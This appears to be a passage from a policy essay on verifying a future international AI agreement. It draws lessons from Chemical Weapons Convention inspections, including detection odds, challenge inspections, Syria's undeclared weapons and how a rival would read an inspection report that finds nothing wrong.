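1 − (1 − 0.045 × 0.5)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 20 percent

The company would have about an even chance of escaping for 30 years. The fictional thiodiglycol plant is in a stricter category. British organisations in that category sent about 105 yearly declarations in total over the ten years to 2025 and received 11 inspections, so the chance of being inspected in a given year was roughly 10 percent. At that rate, and with the same 50 percent chance that inspectors would notice, the OPCW would have about a 40 percent chance of catching the plant's owner within ten years.

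An AI agreement could allow much more frequent inspections. Only a few companies train the most capable models, in a small number of very large data centres, so observers could visit every one each month or stay permanently. If each monthly visit had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance of it going undetected for six months would be less than 2 percent.

The difficulty would then be noticing the violation. If redactions and escorts reduced the chance of noticing it to 2 percent per visit, a year of monthly visits would catch only about 22 percent of violators. That figure assumes that each visit offers an independent chance of detection. If a company hid a training run in records the observers are never allowed to read, more visits would hardly help.

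### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Frequent visits to declared sites cannot uncover undeclared ones. The CWC addresses this with challenge inspections. The Executive Council can block one only by a three-quarters vote, but no state has ever requested one.

Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, gives two reasons why states avoided the procedure during the Syrian civil war (*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2019). They seem to have feared the political risks, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. An accuser presumably also worries that finding nothing will make the accused state look innocent.

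States had other ways to raise their suspicions. After the Salisbury attack in 2018, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme, but according to Trapp they never formally pursued it as a treaty violation. The OPCW sent special teams of inspectors to Syria with the government's consent, but the teams' mandates depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Both governments could then attack the teams' methods, because member states had never agreed on them in advance.

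Member states had also created a stronger rule for Syria in 2013. It required the OPCW to inspect any site that a member state linked to the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the request unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. By 2019, nobody had used that rule either.

The OPCW's staff cannot fill the gap. The Director-General told member states in March 2026 that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative, despite serious allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

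A state might hesitate even more to accuse a nuclear-armed rival with which it trades heavily. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an automatic trigger. Another option would be to give each side a fixed number of visits to undeclared sites every year, with no reason required. If each side normally used all its visits, requesting one would not imply an accusation.

### What Syria did not declare

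Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus led Western governments to threaten air strikes. Within about a year, a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations had eliminated the weapons Syria declared. But from 2014 the OPCW reported gaps in the declaration, and most of its questions were still unresolved when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

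The new government gave inspectors much wider access. By March 2026, they had visited 20 of the more than 100 sites that may have been part of the old weapons programme, and had received tens of thousands of documents. A team sent in May found a large cache of undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warned that remaining stockpiles would be a threat if they fell into the wrong hands. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

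Syria had thus let inspectors verify the destruction of what it declared while it kept other weapons. The inspectors had reported for years that the declaration was incomplete, so any government that read their reports knew not to feel reassured. But the inspectors got the access they needed to confirm their suspicions only after the Syrian government fell. The case is much weaker evidence about inspections of private companies, because the Syrian programme belonged to the state.

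Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Assad's former programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the inspectors' visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. An AI company could delete a model in minutes without leaving any physical remains for inspectors to find.

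### Deterring a company and reassuring a state

A 20 percent chance of detection might be enough to deter a company. Suppose the fictional solvent maker could earn £1 million by secretly selling thiodiglycol to a weapons maker, and would lose that profit if inspectors found out. The sale would lose money on average if the penalty were more than £4 million. Prison sentences and lost customers could easily make the consequences worse than that. The company's own government would also be trying to catch it, with police and customs records that the OPCW does not have.

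A rival state's main worry is that the other government ordered or agreed to a company's cheating. In that case, the officials who escort the observers and approve the redactions would be helping the company cheat, and its own government would not prosecute it. Other states would have to impose any penalty, and they might be too weak to do so if the cheating had succeeded.

A rival state would also tolerate fewer missed violations than a regulator, which may accept missing some offenders as long as most companies obey the law. If the state expected one missed violation to end its independence, it could not accept an 80 percent chance of missing it. Chemical weapons inspections carry less of this risk, because a hidden stock of mustard agent could kill many people but would probably not let one great power subdue another.

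In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections must be more thorough when cheating would succeed faster or change the balance of power more. Their example is that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few extra weapons would matter less. An AI agreement that left both sides with strong models might likewise be easier to verify than one that banned such models.

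Observers could still be useful if a company cheated against its government's wishes. If the observers found the violation and the government punished the company, the rival would have some evidence that the government was sincere.

### What a rival would make of a clean report

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is cheating, and its observers then report finding nothing wrong. How much this lowers the rival's estimate depends on how likely the observers were to detect cheating. The figures below are invented, except for the 20 percent, which comes from the British example.

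| Type of access | Chance of catching a cheat | Rival's estimate after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Rare visits, as at the British plants over ten years | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| Frequent visits, if a cheat would certainly use a declared site | 98 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Frequent visits, if a cheat would use a hidden site 70 percent of the time | 29 percent | 7 percent |

Excellent access to declared sites would therefore do little to reassure a rival that expected cheating elsewhere. Such a rival would also need its own ways to find hidden sites, such as spies, satellites and records of chip sales. States have sometimes managed with intelligence alone. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and foreign spies could easily see them. Observers at AI companies would not have to find every violation,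 as long as a cheat also had to get past the rival's intelligence service.

Redactions would be harder to interpret. An unexpected blank in a log could hide a valuable training method or a forbidden training run, and the Iraqi case suggests that a suspicious government will assume the worst. Part of the remedy is to agree beforehand exactly what the company may cover, and to have it cover the same things on every visit. The rival could then infer nothing from the blanks about whether the company was cheating, and a request to cover something new would stand out, but observers still could not check what the blanks hid.

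An international body could have more access than the rival and report only whether the company had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, both states would have to believe that the body was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The rival would also have to accept the body's finding without seeing the evidence. A government might give that finding some weight, but would probably not rely on it if its survival were at stake.

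Patell and Guest argue that a rival needs only enough reassurance to keep it from going to war, which would make the task easier. A fall from 10 to 7 percent might be enough for a government that already found war unattractive, but it would hardly satisfy one that was considering a first strike because it thought the other side was about to win.

### Whether the answer would come in time

Battleships took so long to build that a slow report was still useful. The final report on a routine OPCW inspection may take 30 days to reach the Director-General. The fictional data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days at 40 percent of full speed. If observers saw the run on its first day and followed the OPCW's timetable, the final report could arrive after the model was finished.

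An agreement could let resident observers report a suspected violation to their government immediately, as the accusing state's observer may do during a challenge inspection. The host would object that a software fault can look like cheating and that it needs time to explain. But the company could continue a forbidden run while the host prepared its explanation, so the agreement might have to require the company to pause any disputed run.

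The harm from a late warning also depends on how the rival could respond. If it had similar chips and methods, it could start its own run when the warning came, and a month's delay in detection would leave it about a month behind. This might be tolerable if the lead stayed at a month. If the new model could speed up AI research, the lead might grow, and a rival with far fewer chips might never catch up. A state in that position would want resident observers with wide access, and AI companies have so far offered foreign governments nothing close to that.
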